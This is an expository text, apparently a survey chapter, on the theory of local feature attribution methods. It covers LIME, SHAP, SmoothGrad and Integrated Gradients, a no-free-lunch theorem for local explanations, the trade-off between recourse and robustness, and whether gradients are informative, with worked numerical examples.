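LIME uses the exponential kernel to weight points by distance. The Shapley kernel gives each set of k features out of d a weight proportional to (d − 1)/[C(d, k)·k·(d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of sets of size k. The weight is infinite at k = 0 and k = d, so g must match f exactly at the baseline and at x₀, which makes the attributions complete. For occlusion, g fits the drop in the score from setting the chosen feature to 0, rather than the score itself.

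Gradient matching compares slopes. For SmoothGrad, the average loss is

E‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖²

The mean of a set of vectors minimizes the average squared distance to them, so the best w is the average gradient over the noisy copies. As σ shrinks to 0, the copies converge to x₀ and the average approaches the raw gradient at x₀, if the gradient is continuous there.

For IG, each feature has a multiplier, and the loss compares slopes with respect to these multipliers. By the chain rule, the slope of f with respect to feature i's multiplier is xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. Averaging this slope as all the multipliers move together from 0 to 1 gives IG with a zero baseline. If they stay close to 1, the average gives gradient times input. Apart from IG's factor xᵢ, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and IG therefore differ only in where they sample the gradient of f. The raw gradient samples it at x₀, SmoothGrad at points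 around x₀, and IG along the line from the baseline to x₀.

C-LIME uses the same cloud as SmoothGrad but looks only at scores. For Gaussian noise, a result called Stein's lemma states that

E[ξᵢ·f(x₀ + ξ)] = σ²·E[∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀ + ξ)]

Dividing the left side by the variance σ² gives the least-squares slope, so with many samples C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same attribution. The lemma requires a function without jumps. A decision tree has jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad assigns zero to every feature, while C-LIME's slopes still reflect the jumps.

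LIME's neighbourhood is also adjustable in size. *GLIME* (2023) shows that, for images, weighting the samples is equivalent to keeping each patch independently with probability e^(1/σ²)/(1 + e^(1/σ²)). A typical sample keeps 98% of the patches when σ = 0.5 and about half when σ is very large.

Some methods do not fit the framework. DeepLIFT, which passes attributions backwards through a network, lacks implementation invariance, so its attributions can differ between networks that compute the same function f, whereas the best approximation to f depends only on f. Methods that discard the signs of gradients do not fit either, because they can never return a negative slope. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the table unchanged. It notes that researchers now fit linear functions in a similar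 way to attribute outputs to training examples and to a model's internal components.

### The no free lunch theorem

The theorem needs a measure of how far f is from being simple. Take the largest loss of each g over all possible inputs, and then choose the g for which this is smallest:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ(f, g, x)

Han and colleagues prove that if an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x₀, then its loss reaches at least d(f, G) somewhere in another neighbourhood of x₀.

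For the proof, let x_bad be the input at which g* has its largest loss, and let the new neighbourhood be the uniform distribution on the line segment from x₀ to x_bad. Since the segment contains x_bad, the largest loss of g* on it equals the largest loss of g* over all inputs. That loss is at least d(f, G), as it is for every member of G.

For example, suppose f(x) = x² on [0, 2] is explained at x = 1, with straight lines as the simple functions and absolute error as the loss. The raw gradient is 2, which gives the tangent 2x − 1. The tangent's error is (x − 1)², which is at most 0.01 within 0.1 of the input but reaches 1 at both ends of the interval.

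The line 2x − 0.5 has a maximum error of 0.5, which occurs at 0, 1 and 2, and no line does better. A better line would have to be above −0.5 at 0 and above 3.5 at 2. It would then be above 1.5 at 1, where f is 1, so its error there would exceed 0.5. So d(f, G) = 0.5, and the tangent's error of 1 is consistent with the theorem.

IG with baseline 0 gives 1, the function's average slope between 0 and 1, so its line through (1, 1) is y = x. The table gives the maximum error of each of the three lines over three ranges. Each line has the smallest maximum error in one of the ranges.

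| Line | Within 0.1 of the input | From 0 to 1 | From 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent, 2x − 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| IG slope, x | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Best over [0, 2], 2x − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tangent and the best line have the same slope and differ only in their constant. Both give an attribution of 2, so in this example the theorem describes a conflict between predictions, not attributions. Attributions do conflict for the job-tenure part of the credit score, min(x, 1), explained at x = 2. The best slope is 0 near the input but 0.5 over [0, 2]. The best line over that interval, 0.5x + 0.25, has a largest error of 0.25, while the flat line through the input is off by 1 at x = 0.

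### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem covers every f outside G, which includes almost every neural network when G is the class of linear functions. It is this general because the proof does not depend on ε or on the method used to obtain g*. If ε is at least d(f, G), the "other" neighbourhood can be the original one, so there is a trade-off only when the error of g* is below d(f, G) in some neighbourhood.

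*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes a similar point about program length. If the shortest program for g is shorter than the shortest program for f, the two functions must differ somewhere. This doesn't show how large the difference is, whereas d(f, G) is a lower bound on the worst error.

The bound depends on which inputs count as possible. On an interval of length L, the best line for x² has a largest error of L²/8, which is 0.5 on [0, 2] and 50 on [0, 20]. Extending the interval raises the bound without changing how well the tangent fits near 1. The theorem concerns the largest error in a neighbourhood, which can be much higher than the average. Between 0 and 1, the tangent's average error is 1/3, below d(f, G), but the average would be close to 1 if most of the neighbourhood's points were near 0.

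A more serious limitation is that nobody may care about the bad neighbourhood. An applicant who can change x by at most 0.1 loses nothing because the tangent is wrong at 0. (Complete and linear methods can mislead even within the region of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues show, but that takes a different theorem.)

Some commonly used neighbourhoods contain inputs that cannot exist. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added Gaussian noise to five numerical features from US census records, and 73% of the resulting inputs broke a physical constraint, usually by having a negative capital gain or loss. Most people have zero for both, and noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of their samples. Noise with the same correlations as the data did no better. Using such inputs can be reasonable if someone wants to know how f behaves on strange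 inputs, but an explanation fitted to them may not suit a real applicant.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proposed a way to evaluate explanations on realistic inputs. The usual measure is how well the explanation of a real input predicts f at perturbed copies of that input. They instead measure how well explanations made for the perturbed copies predict f at the real input, so the errors concern the kind of inputs f will receive in use.

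The choice of neighbourhood can also reverse the sign of an attribution. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) computes SHAP values with a baseline distribution concentrated on inputs similar to x₀. In one example, temperature gets a negative attribution relative to similar inputs and a positive one relative to the whole population. Both can be correct because the baselines differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends reporting the perturbation distribution along with the attribution.

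### Errors close to the input

A function fitted over a wide neighbourhood of x₀ can be less accurate near x₀ than further away, unlike a tangent, which is most accurate near x₀. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 inputs at which the predicted probability was close to 0.5. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic function to the network's outputs on 3,000 noisy copies and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each feature.

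| Distance from the input | Share of test copies | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The error near the input was twice the overall error, which mostly reflects the distant copies. At the explained inputs, the fitted probability was off by 0.19 on average. Burger also compared the fits with a constant prediction, and the logistic functions removed 74% of the constant's error overall but only 26% within 0.3 of the input. The explained inputs lie on the boundary between the classes, where the fit may be unusually hard, so the gap may differ in size for typical inputs.

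A smaller neighbourhood usually helps. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another way of fitting local models, tests it on three kinds of neural network and six datasets. The fit was best at small radii, with an R² of up to 0.908 at a radius of 0.2, and declined as the radius grew. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.)

Explanations that are about equally accurate over a neighbourhood can rank different features first. In another of Burger's experiments, on a random forest trained on census data, drawing a new sample from the same neighbourhood changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling some or all of the features independently, which breaks the links between them, changed it in 16 to 20% of cases. The mean squared error on nearby real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so a user comparing the explanations only by error would have had almost no reason to prefer one ranking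 to another.

### Recovering functions that are already simple

Since accuracy depends on the neighbourhood, Han and colleagues look for a way to test methods that doesn't depend on it. Their guiding principle is that when f belongs to G, a method should return f itself for at least one setting of its noise. The no free lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because d(f, G) = 0 in this case.

For a linear function f(x) = w·x, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return w and pass. IG, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return wᵢxᵢ for each feature and fail. No complete method with a zero baseline can meet this strict standard, because its attributions must add up to w·x₀, and the entries of w generally do not.

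The failure is partly a matter of units, since anyone who knows x₀ can divide the attribution by xᵢ unless xᵢ is 0. Han and colleagues trace it to the loss, which compares f at x_ξ with g at the multipliers ξ instead of at x_ξ. Evaluating g at x_ξ makes IG pass, and amounts to leaving out IG's multiplication by xᵢ. Because of the same mismatch, the original losses of these five methods do not meet the framework's own condition for a valid loss on continuous data, so the methods fit the framework less well than the table suggests.

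For LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, the correction is not always enough. Suppose G contains sine waves of every frequency and we want to explain f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1. These methods evaluate f only at x = 0 and x = 1. Both f and sin(2πx) are 0 at those points, so the methods cannot distinguish them.

The resulting advice depends on the type of data. For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME or the corrected versions of IG and gradient times input. For features that are either 0 or 1, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, because continuous noise would produce invalid inputs. None of the eight methods passes for features with several discrete values, so Han and colleagues suggest designing a new one with suitable noise.

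The principle is a reasonable sanity check, but a method that passes it can be inaccurate when f is not simple. At the saturated input of the credit score, the raw gradient passes but does not show the point that job tenure added to the score. The user must still choose a neighbourhood.

### What the experiments add

Han and colleagues ran their experiments on two datasets. They used the first to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries (2,938 records), and the second to predict repayment of home-equity credit from 24 features of applicants (9,871 records). For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, which had three, five and eight hidden layers respectively. They then explained 100 test inputs with all eight methods except C-LIME.

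They first compared standard implementations with the corresponding fits from the framework and found very similar attributions. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient formed one group, and the other five methods formed another. In a second experiment, with linear regression as f, the first group recovered the weights and the second group recovered the weights times the input, as the theory predicts.

The third experiment was meant to illustrate the no free lunch theorem. For each explanation, Han and colleagues took the features with the lowest attributions and either set them to 0 or added Gaussian noise to them. If the explanation is good, altering these features should hardly change the prediction. The five methods that multiply by the input did best when features were set to 0, while SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best with added noise. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they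 altered the features with the highest attributions, which should change the prediction a lot if the explanation is good.

However, this pattern can also occur when f is linear. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10). Setting x₁ to 0 changes the score by 3, and setting x₂ to 0 changes it by 10. Adding noise of the same size to each feature makes x₁ three times as influential as x₂. The slopes (3, 1) therefore rank the features correctly for noise, and the products of slope and input value, (3, 10), rank them correctly for removal, even though the theorem imposes no trade-off for linear f.

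Han and colleagues do report the same pattern for their regressions. Their neural networks may also have been close to linear, since all three had a test accuracy of 75% on the credit data, compared with 74% for logistic regression. The experiment is good evidence that methods score better on a benchmark that uses the same kind of perturbation as they do, but weak evidence about how much accuracy an explanation must lose when f is complicated. Burger's measurements at different distances are more direct evidence about that loss.

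### Measuring how far an explanation reaches

One can take an explanation g and measure where it is accurate, instead of choosing a neighbourhood in advance. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest box centred on x₀ in which g meets a chosen standard of accuracy. For the tangent to x² at 1, the box extends 0.1 to each side if the user tolerates an error of 0.01, and 0.5 if the user tolerates 0.25.

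Their algorithm only needs to query f. It samples inputs in a box and compares f with g on each one. If every sample meets the standard, it tries a box twice as wide. If any sample fails, it tries a width halfway between the last one that passed and the one that failed. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, also search for boxes in which a local model matches f, and present each box as a range for each feature. They found that misleading explanations had much poorer regions, so a poor region can serve as a warning.

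A box found by sampling has only a probabilistic guarantee. If g fails on a share p of the box, the chance that Q uniformly random queries all miss the failures is at most e^(−pQ). With 1,000 queries and failures on 1% of the box, this is about 0.00005. If g fails on only 0.01%, the queries miss the failures about 90% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore also propose an adaptive version, which makes more queries around the samples where g has done worst so far.

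## Can an explanation be stable and still show how to change the decision?

Someone who has been refused a loan may care more about what to change before applying again than about how closely an explanation fits the model. Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for some continuous functions, no feature attribution method can always give such advice and also be robust.

### What the theorem asks of an explanation

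Their definition of recourse starts with a utility function u(x, y), which measures how good it would be for a user at x to move to y. The user is satisfied if u(x, y) is at least a threshold τ. If an applicant only wants approval, u(x, y) can be the new score f(y), with τ as the pass mark. If a user wants the score to rise by a given amount, u(x, y) can be f(y) − f(x), with τ as that amount. If a user wants to raise a probability by a fifth, u(x, y) can be f(y)/f(x), with τ = 1.2.

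The user can move a distance of at most δ. A constraint set C(x) can rule out further changes, for instance by fixing the user's age, by limiting how many features can change at once, or by allowing moves only in certain directions. The inputs that are both within reach and good enough are

T(x) = {y in C(x) : ‖y − x‖ ≤ δ and u(x, y) ≥ τ}

An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, at every x where T(x) is not empty, x + α·φ(x) lies in T(x) for some α > 0. φ(x) may point in any direction that reaches T(x), even if another is easier. It can be zero only if the user is already satisfied or has no way to succeed, because a zero attribution leaves the user at x.

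Robustness means that φ(x) is continuous in x. Some researchers require a stronger condition, usually that φ be Lipschitz. The theorem covers this condition too, because every Lipschitz attribution is continuous. SmoothGrad and C-LIME always give Lipschitz attributions. IG is continuous for smooth functions, but for min(x₁, x₂) it jumps where the two features become equal, although Fokkema and colleagues describe it as continuous by design.

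Much of the literature on recourse uses "robust" in another sense. In *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), for example, robust advice stays valid when the model changes. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that advice can become invalid because people follow it. If many applicants do so and the bank refits its model, the new model may refuse them again. Neither problem arises here, since f stays fixed.

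### One function that defeats every method

Suppose f(x) = x² − 1, the user wants f(x) to be at least 0, and steps can have length at most 1. The user is refused when x is strictly between −1 and 1, because f(x) is negative there.

An applicant at 0.1 can reach any input from −0.9 to 1.1. The only approved inputs in that range are those from 1 to 1.1, so the attribution at 0.1 must be positive. The same is true of every x between 0 and 1, while for every x between −1 and 0 the attribution must be negative. At 0, both −1 and 1 are exactly one step away, so T(0) = {−1, 1}, and the attribution may have either sign but cannot be zero. But a continuous function that is negative just to the left of 0 and positive just to the right must be zero at 0. So no attribution for this f is both recourse sensitive and robust.

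The argument makes no assumption about how the method computes φ, so a method with complete knowledge of f and unlimited computing time could still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues treat recourse as a hypothesis test. They cover a wider range of functions, but only for complete and linear methods, so their analysis doesn't apply to counterfactuals.

The two properties conflict only when the longest permitted step is at least 1 but less than 2. In that range, applicants in the middle can reach approval in at least one direction, while applicants near either end can reach it only by moving toward that end. If the limit is less than 1, an applicant at 0 cannot reach approval, so the attribution may be zero there, and φ(x) = x has both properties. If the limit is 2 or more, every refused applicant can reach 1. An attribution of 1 − x² between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere, is then continuous and points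 them all to the right.

### How badly the common methods fail

The gradient of f(x) = x² − 1 is 2x. SmoothGrad also gives 2x at any noise level, because the noise averages out. IG with baseline 0 gives f(x) − f(0) = x², as completeness requires when there is only one feature, and baseline SHAP gives the same. The table shows which refused applicants get no useful direction when steps have a maximum length of 1.

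| Method | Attribution for −1 < x < 1 | Where it fails to give recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, SmoothGrad | 2x | Only at 0 |
| IG, baseline SHAP (baseline 0) | x² | From −1 to 0, including 0 |
| IG, baseline SHAP (baseline 1) | x² − 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual | 1 − x if x > 0, −1 − x if x < 0 | Nowhere, but it jumps at 0 |

The theorem guarantees only that a robust method fails somewhere. In this example, the gradient fails at a single input, while IG fails for half of the refused applicants. Changing the baseline does not help. Since f(x) = f(−x), every complete method gives the same attribution at x and −x, but those two applicants need to move in opposite directions.

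Fokkema and colleagues give a different example for IG, f(x) = exp(−x²), in which the user wants to reduce the score by a given factor. With baseline 0, the attribution is f(x) − 1, which is zero at x = 0 and negative everywhere else, so it points left for every user except the one at 0. This is the wrong direction for any user at x > δ, because every permitted step to the left raises the score. The user at 0 gets no direction, although they could succeed by moving either way.

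They illustrate the problem for LIME and SHAP with a model that accepts or rejects profile pictures according to contrast. The score is (p − b)², where p is the average brightness of the person and b is that of the background. The model accepts a picture if the score is at least about 5,961, a difference of about 77 grey levels. This is the function x² again, with x = p − b, and a user can reach the threshold by making the background either darker or lighter.

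The gradient methods and one version of LIME indicated a successful change for one rejected picture, but no method did for another. In the second picture, the gradient was 0 at every pixel, which means the person and the background were equally bright on average. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative value, and a version of LIME that treated the person and the background as two patches gave every pixel the same large positive value. Changing every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the contrast, so these attributions were no more useful than the zero gradient.

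The team's IG formula in this experiment leaves out the multiplication by pixel values. Restoring it would not change any signs, since pixel values are never negative, and the second picture would still get zeros. The pictures show that LIME and SHAP can fail in this way, but not how often they do on real models. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports a related failure on credit data, in which SHAP and LIME highlight features that the applicant cannot use to change the prediction.

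### The general proof

The full theorem holds for any δ > 0 and any utility that depends only on the old and new scores. It assumes that going from some score z₁ to another score z₂ satisfies the user and staying at z₁ does not. It also assumes that the inputs include a line segment longer than δ along which the user may move freely. Under these conditions, some continuous f has no attribution that is both recourse sensitive and robust.

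With one feature and δ = 1, the proof uses a function whose score is z₁ for x between −0.75 and 0.75, changes steadily to z₂ by the time x reaches −0.875 or 0.875, and stays there. A user between −0.75 and −0.25 cannot get past 0.75 by moving right, so they must move left. A user between 0.25 and 0.75 must move right. Everyone on the flat part between −0.75 and 0.75 can reach z₂ on at least one side. An attribution that points users in a direction that works is negative at −0.25 and positive at 0.25. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, at an input where the user could have succeeded.

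To extend this to several features, let f depend on only one of them, xᵢ, in the same way. As xᵢ increases with the other features fixed, entry i of the attribution must change from negative to positive, so it is zero at some input on the flat part. The other entries may be nonzero there, but following the attribution doesn't change xᵢ, so the score stays at z₁.

The conflict can also involve several features at once. Suppose that f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 for two features, so that the model refuses everyone inside the unit circle, and that δ is at least 1 but less than 2. Everyone inside can get out by moving a distance of at most δ, but someone just inside the circle cannot do so by moving straight through the centre, because the opposite side is more than δ away.

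We can draw the attribution at each input just inside the circle as an arrow. None of these arrows points straight at the centre, so they must make one full turn as we go once around the circle. If the arrows vary continuously and are never zero, the number of full turns cannot change as we shrink the loop towards the centre. But on a tiny loop around the centre, all the arrows are almost equal to the arrow at the centre, so they cannot make a full turn. The attribution must therefore be zero somewhere inside the circle, even though recourse exists there. Fokkema and colleagues prove this with the Poincaré–Bohl theorem, which generalises the fact that a continuous function cannot change sign without being zero somewhere.

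### Counterfactual explanations

Subtracting the input x from a counterfactual y gives an attribution, y − x. If y is the nearest input that satisfies the user, this attribution is always recourse sensitive, because it leads to y whenever y is within reach. The theorem therefore implies that the attribution cannot always be robust. For x² − 1, it jumps from −1 to 1 as x passes 0. For the circle, the nearest way out is directly away from the centre, so two applicants on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and choosing any one of them still leaves a jump.

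The nearest counterfactual can jump like this even when the theorem's conditions don't hold. In the x² − 1 example, it still jumps at 0 if users can take steps of length 2, although telling everyone to move right would be both robust and recourse sensitive. The jump occurs wherever the shortest route switches. For every method to fail, nearby users must also have no shared route through which the advice could change gradually.

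### When both properties are possible

Fokkema and colleagues consider a user who wants to reach a preferred class, with no constraints besides the distance limit. They prove that the nearest counterfactual is robust if f is continuous and the set of inputs in that class is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Every input then has exactly one nearest point in the set, and that point moves continuously with the input. The convexity condition holds for concave functions, including linear ones.

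The credit score from the worked example, min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂, is concave. The bank approves applications that score at least 1, so refused applicants can get stable advice. An applicant at (0, 0) would be told to move to (0.8, 0.4), and an applicant close to (0, 0) would get a nearby target.

With the same function, the nearest counterfactual can be unstable when an approved applicant asks what would have led to refusal, because the refused inputs do not form a convex set. At (2, 1.62), two points on the boundary are equally close, at a distance of about 1.62. One is (2, 0), which means losing all savings, and the other is about (0.55, 0.89), which mostly means less time in the job. A small change in savings determines which is nearest. No other attribution can avoid the problem. For any limit on step size, some applicant is exactly that far from both parts of the boundary, and neighbours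 on one side can reach only the first part while neighbours on the other side can reach only the second.

Convexity is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Fokkema and colleagues show that the nearest counterfactual is continuous wherever it is unique, provided the set of satisfactory inputs is closed and itself varies continuously with x. Suppose f(x) = exp(b‖x‖) with b > 0, and the user wants to double the score. The user must move outwards by ln(2)/b. The satisfactory inputs lie on or outside a circle or sphere, so they do not form a convex set. But the nearest one is unique except when x = 0, so the method is robust if 0 is not a possible input.

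For a single feature, they found an exact test. Let L be the set of inputs from which the user can succeed by lowering x, R the set from which the user can succeed by raising it, and O the set at which the user is already satisfied. A robust and recourse-sensitive attribution exists exactly when one can assign each input in L, R or O to one of the sets that contain it, under two conditions:

- No input assigned to L is a limit of inputs assigned to R, or the reverse.
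- No input assigned to L or R is a limit of inputs assigned to O.

Given such an assignment, one can construct a continuous attribution that is negative on the inputs assigned to L, positive on those assigned to R, and zero on those assigned to O. Conversely, the signs of any suitable attribution give such an assignment. For x² − 1 with steps of at most 1, inputs between −1 and 0 must go to L and those between 0 and 1 must go to R. The input 0 qualifies for both, but it is a limit of each group, so assigning it to either breaks the first condition.

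The test extends to several features if the user can change only one at a time. This restriction can create a conflict even when the preferred class is convex. Suppose that users just outside the unit circle want to get inside it. Someone directly to the right of it must lower x₁, and someone directly above it must lower x₂. In between, either change works, but an attribution that may point along only one axis cannot change continuously from one axis to the other without being zero somewhere. If users could change both features at once, the attribution could always point towards the centre and would vary continuously. Fokkema and colleagues have no exact test for that case, because there are infinitely many possible directions.

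### What the ways out cost

Fokkema and colleagues argue that when the two properties conflict, recourse should come first, since it is the purpose of the explanation. They consider accepting that the nearest counterfactual jumps at some inputs. With a preferred class and no constraints, the inputs that have more than one nearest counterfactual have total area (or volume) zero, so hardly anyone is exactly at one. But everyone close to such an input has a near neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases that could be every user.

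One could instead keep a continuous attribution and accept that it fails at a few inputs. The gradient of x² − 1, for example, is continuous and fails only at 0. However, advice based on it is hardly more stable than a counterfactual. The gradient is 0.02 for an applicant at x = 0.01 and −0.02 for one at x = −0.01. These values are close, but they have opposite signs, so the two applicants get opposite advice, and only the direction matters for recourse. If the bank rounds attributions to one decimal place, both applicants see 0 and get no advice.

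One of these two applicants can succeed only by moving right and the other only by moving left, so no explanation could give both the same useful direction. The abrupt change in advice reflects that real difference. A continuous attribution obscures it by becoming very small.

Another remedy is to use only models for which the conflict does not arise, such as linear classifiers. This is very restrictive, because adding a single quadratic feature can bring the conflict back. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to affect most models used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks, but they do not measure how often it occurs.

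A less drastic option is to explain f in terms of new features. The function x₁² + x₂² − 1 also separates the inside of the unit circle from the outside, and it is linear in x₁² and x₂². An attribution that covers these squares as well as the original features can be continuous and still show someone at the centre that they need to increase the squares. The user then has to work out which direction to move in. At the centre any direction works, but closer to the circle some directions need too long a step, and the user has to check the entries for x₁ and x₂ to choose a good one. The method also depends on finding new features that make f linear and that people understand.

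The remaining suggestion, from Fokkema and colleagues, is to make robustness easier to achieve by giving a set of directions or counterfactuals instead of one. How much this helps depends on how continuity is defined for sets. One definition uses the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any option in either set to the nearest option in the other. For the function x² − 1 with steps of at most 1, the reachable options are all close to 1 when x is just above 0, and all close to −1 when x is just below. The set at 0 would have to be close to both {1} and {−1}, which is impossible. So even a set-valued explanation cannot be continuous in this sense if every option must be within reach.

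Under a weaker definition, upper hemi-continuity, options can disappear suddenly as x moves slightly away from a given input, but distant new ones cannot appear. The set of all reachable solutions, T(x), satisfies this definition in the example. The applicant at 0 is given both −1 and 1, while a neighbour is given only one of them. This improves on a single counterfactual because the applicant at 0 gets the options of the neighbours on both sides, but neighbours on opposite sides of 0 still get completely different lists.

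*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) also allows an explanation to contain several counterfactuals. It calls a method robust if the distance between the sets of counterfactuals for two nearby inputs is at most proportional to the distance between the inputs. It considers two set distances, one based on the average distance between counterfactuals and one on the maximum. With the maximum, losing the counterfactual −1 in the x² − 1 example is a change of 2. With the average, losing one counterfactual matters less when the set is large, so the choice of distance partly determines how robust a method appears.

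The sets can be perfectly stable if they are allowed to include options that are out of reach. In the x² − 1 example, the bank could tell every refused applicant about both −1 and 1. For the unit circle, three equally spaced points on the circle are enough, because everyone inside is within a distance of 1 of at least one of them. Each applicant must then work out which options are feasible. This may be reasonable if applicants know their own limits better than the bank does. But everyone gets the same list, so the explanation is no longer local.

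## Does the gradient at a point reveal anything beyond the prediction?

An applicant who learns that the score is 1.5 and the gradient is (0, 0.5) will probably conclude that slightly more savings would mean a slightly higher score. This is a claim about another input, such as (2, 1.1), where the tangent gives 1.55. Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation can justify any such claim. For the gradient, their answer depends on what the applicant already knows about f. The gradient is informative if the applicant knows a limit on how fast it changes. Knowing only that f is differentiable is not enough, even with a limit on the gradient's size.

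### What counts as information

Let F be the function class. Once the user knows the prediction f(x₀), the functions that remain possible are

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

An explanation E(f, x₀) narrows these down to

F_explain = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

The explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, so that the user can rule out at least one function. An explanation is trivial if the provider invents it without looking at f, or if it only names the largest feature of x₀.

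Ruling out one function means little when infinitely many remain, so the second definition compares predictions. Each function g gives a pattern of scores (g(x₁), …, g(xₙ)) on n other inputs x₁, …, xₙ drawn at random from the input distribution. The explanation is informative for samples of size n if, with positive probability, some function in F_predict produces a pattern that no function in F_explain produces.

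A method is informative for F if, for every f in F and almost every x₀, its explanations are informative for all sufficiently large n. It is fully uninformative if, for every f in F and almost every x₀, its explanations are uninformative for every n. "Almost every x₀" means all x₀ except a set with probability zero. The gradient results assume that the set of inputs is closed and bounded and that the probability density is positive throughout it.

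An explanation counts as informative if it excludes even a single pattern, so the definition is easy to satisfy in one respect. The definition also does not specify what the user learns or how to extract it. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

An earlier version of the paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. It assigns each sampled input a random sign σᵢ = ±1, finds the largest value of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·g(xᵢ) over the set, and averages over samples and signs. An explanation counted as informative if it lowered this number. Any such explanation is also informative under the new definition, because two sets with the same patterns have the same complexity. The new definition also counts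 some explanations that the earlier one didn't, so calling an explanation uninformative is now a stronger claim. For example, if the score at x₁ could be anything from −1 to 1 and an explanation excludes only 0, the largest value of σ₁·g(x₁) is still 1.

Under both definitions, the class of functions matters, not the simplicity of f itself, although the earlier title could suggest otherwise. For example, if a user knows that f is one of two extremely complicated functions with the same score but different gradients at x₀, the gradient identifies f completely.

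### Linear functions and shallow trees

For linear functions with bounded coefficients, F_explain contains only f. F_predict also contains linear functions with other slopes, which give different scores at almost every other input, so the gradient is informative even for n = 1. Günther and colleagues show that for this class, knowing only the gradient's largest entry and which feature it belongs to is already informative. But the gradient adds nothing if the user already knows that f is linear with gradient (1, 1, …, 1), so an explanation can be uninformative when the class is too small as well as when it is too large.

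Decision trees show how an explanation can be non-trivial and still uninformative. If each split in a depth-three tree compares one feature with a threshold, the tree's gradient is 0 except where the tree jumps. A gradient of 0 at x₀ is non-trivial because it rules out some trees, but these are only the trees that jump exactly at x₀.

Suppose the explained input x₀ has x₁ = 2, and the sampled inputs have x₁ values of 0.7, 1.4 and 3.1. Let g be a tree that jumps at x₀ because it sends inputs with x₁ ≥ 2 one way and the rest the other way. Moving this threshold from 2 to 1.9 removes the jump at x₀. Each of the four inputs still goes the same way as before, so their scores do not change. The same adjustment works for any split and any finite sample, because with probability 1 no sampled input shares a feature value with x₀. The explanation therefore rules out none of the patterns that were possible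 before it.

### When f can be any differentiable function

The proof for differentiable functions also takes a function that the gradient rules out and repairs it without changing its scores on the sample. Let g be any function in F_predict, and draw a sample x₁, …, xₙ. With probability 1, none of these inputs is x₀, so some ball of radius ε around x₀ contains none of them. Choose a smooth function φ that equals 1 within ε/2 of x₀ and 0 at distances of ε or more, and define

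h(x) = g(x) + φ(x)·(f(x) − g(x))

The function h equals f in the inner ball, so it has the same score and gradient as f at x₀. It equals g outside the larger ball, so it has the same scores as g on the whole sample. It is differentiable because φ, f and g are. Therefore h is in F_explain and produces the same pattern as g. Since g was arbitrary, the gradient excludes no pattern and is fully uninformative for this class.

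For example, let f(x) = x and g(x) = −x, with x₀ = 0 and the nearest sampled input 0.01 away. The function h equals x within 0.005 of 0 and −x at distances of 0.01 or more. The user receives a slope of 1 at x₀, but every sampled score comes from −x, which has a slope of −1.

This is consistent with the definition of a derivative, which guarantees that the tangent becomes accurate close enough to x₀ but does not specify how close. For any finite set of other inputs, the region where the tangent is accurate may be too small to contain any of them.

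The same construction works for a much smaller class that Günther and colleagues call noisy linear functions, which are differentiable and stay within a fixed ε of a linear function. For example, x + 0.005·sin(1000x) is never more than 0.005 from the line x, but its slope at 0 is 6. Replacing g by f near x₀ keeps the function in the class if the ball is small enough, because f and g have the same score at x₀ and so are almost equal close to it. For this class, one more prediction would be more informative than the gradient. With ε = 0.005, the scores at two inputs a distance of 1 apart determine the slope of the underlying line in that direction to within 0.01.

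### Why a limit on the gradient is not enough

Suppose the user also knows that the gradient of f is continuous and always shorter than some limit α. The function h from the last proof may now be too steep, since it has to get from f to g within a small ball. Günther and colleagues instead add a tiny wave to g:

h(x) = g(x) + φ(x)·(1/k)·sin(k·⟨v, x − x₀⟩), where v = ∇f(x₀) − ∇g(x₀)

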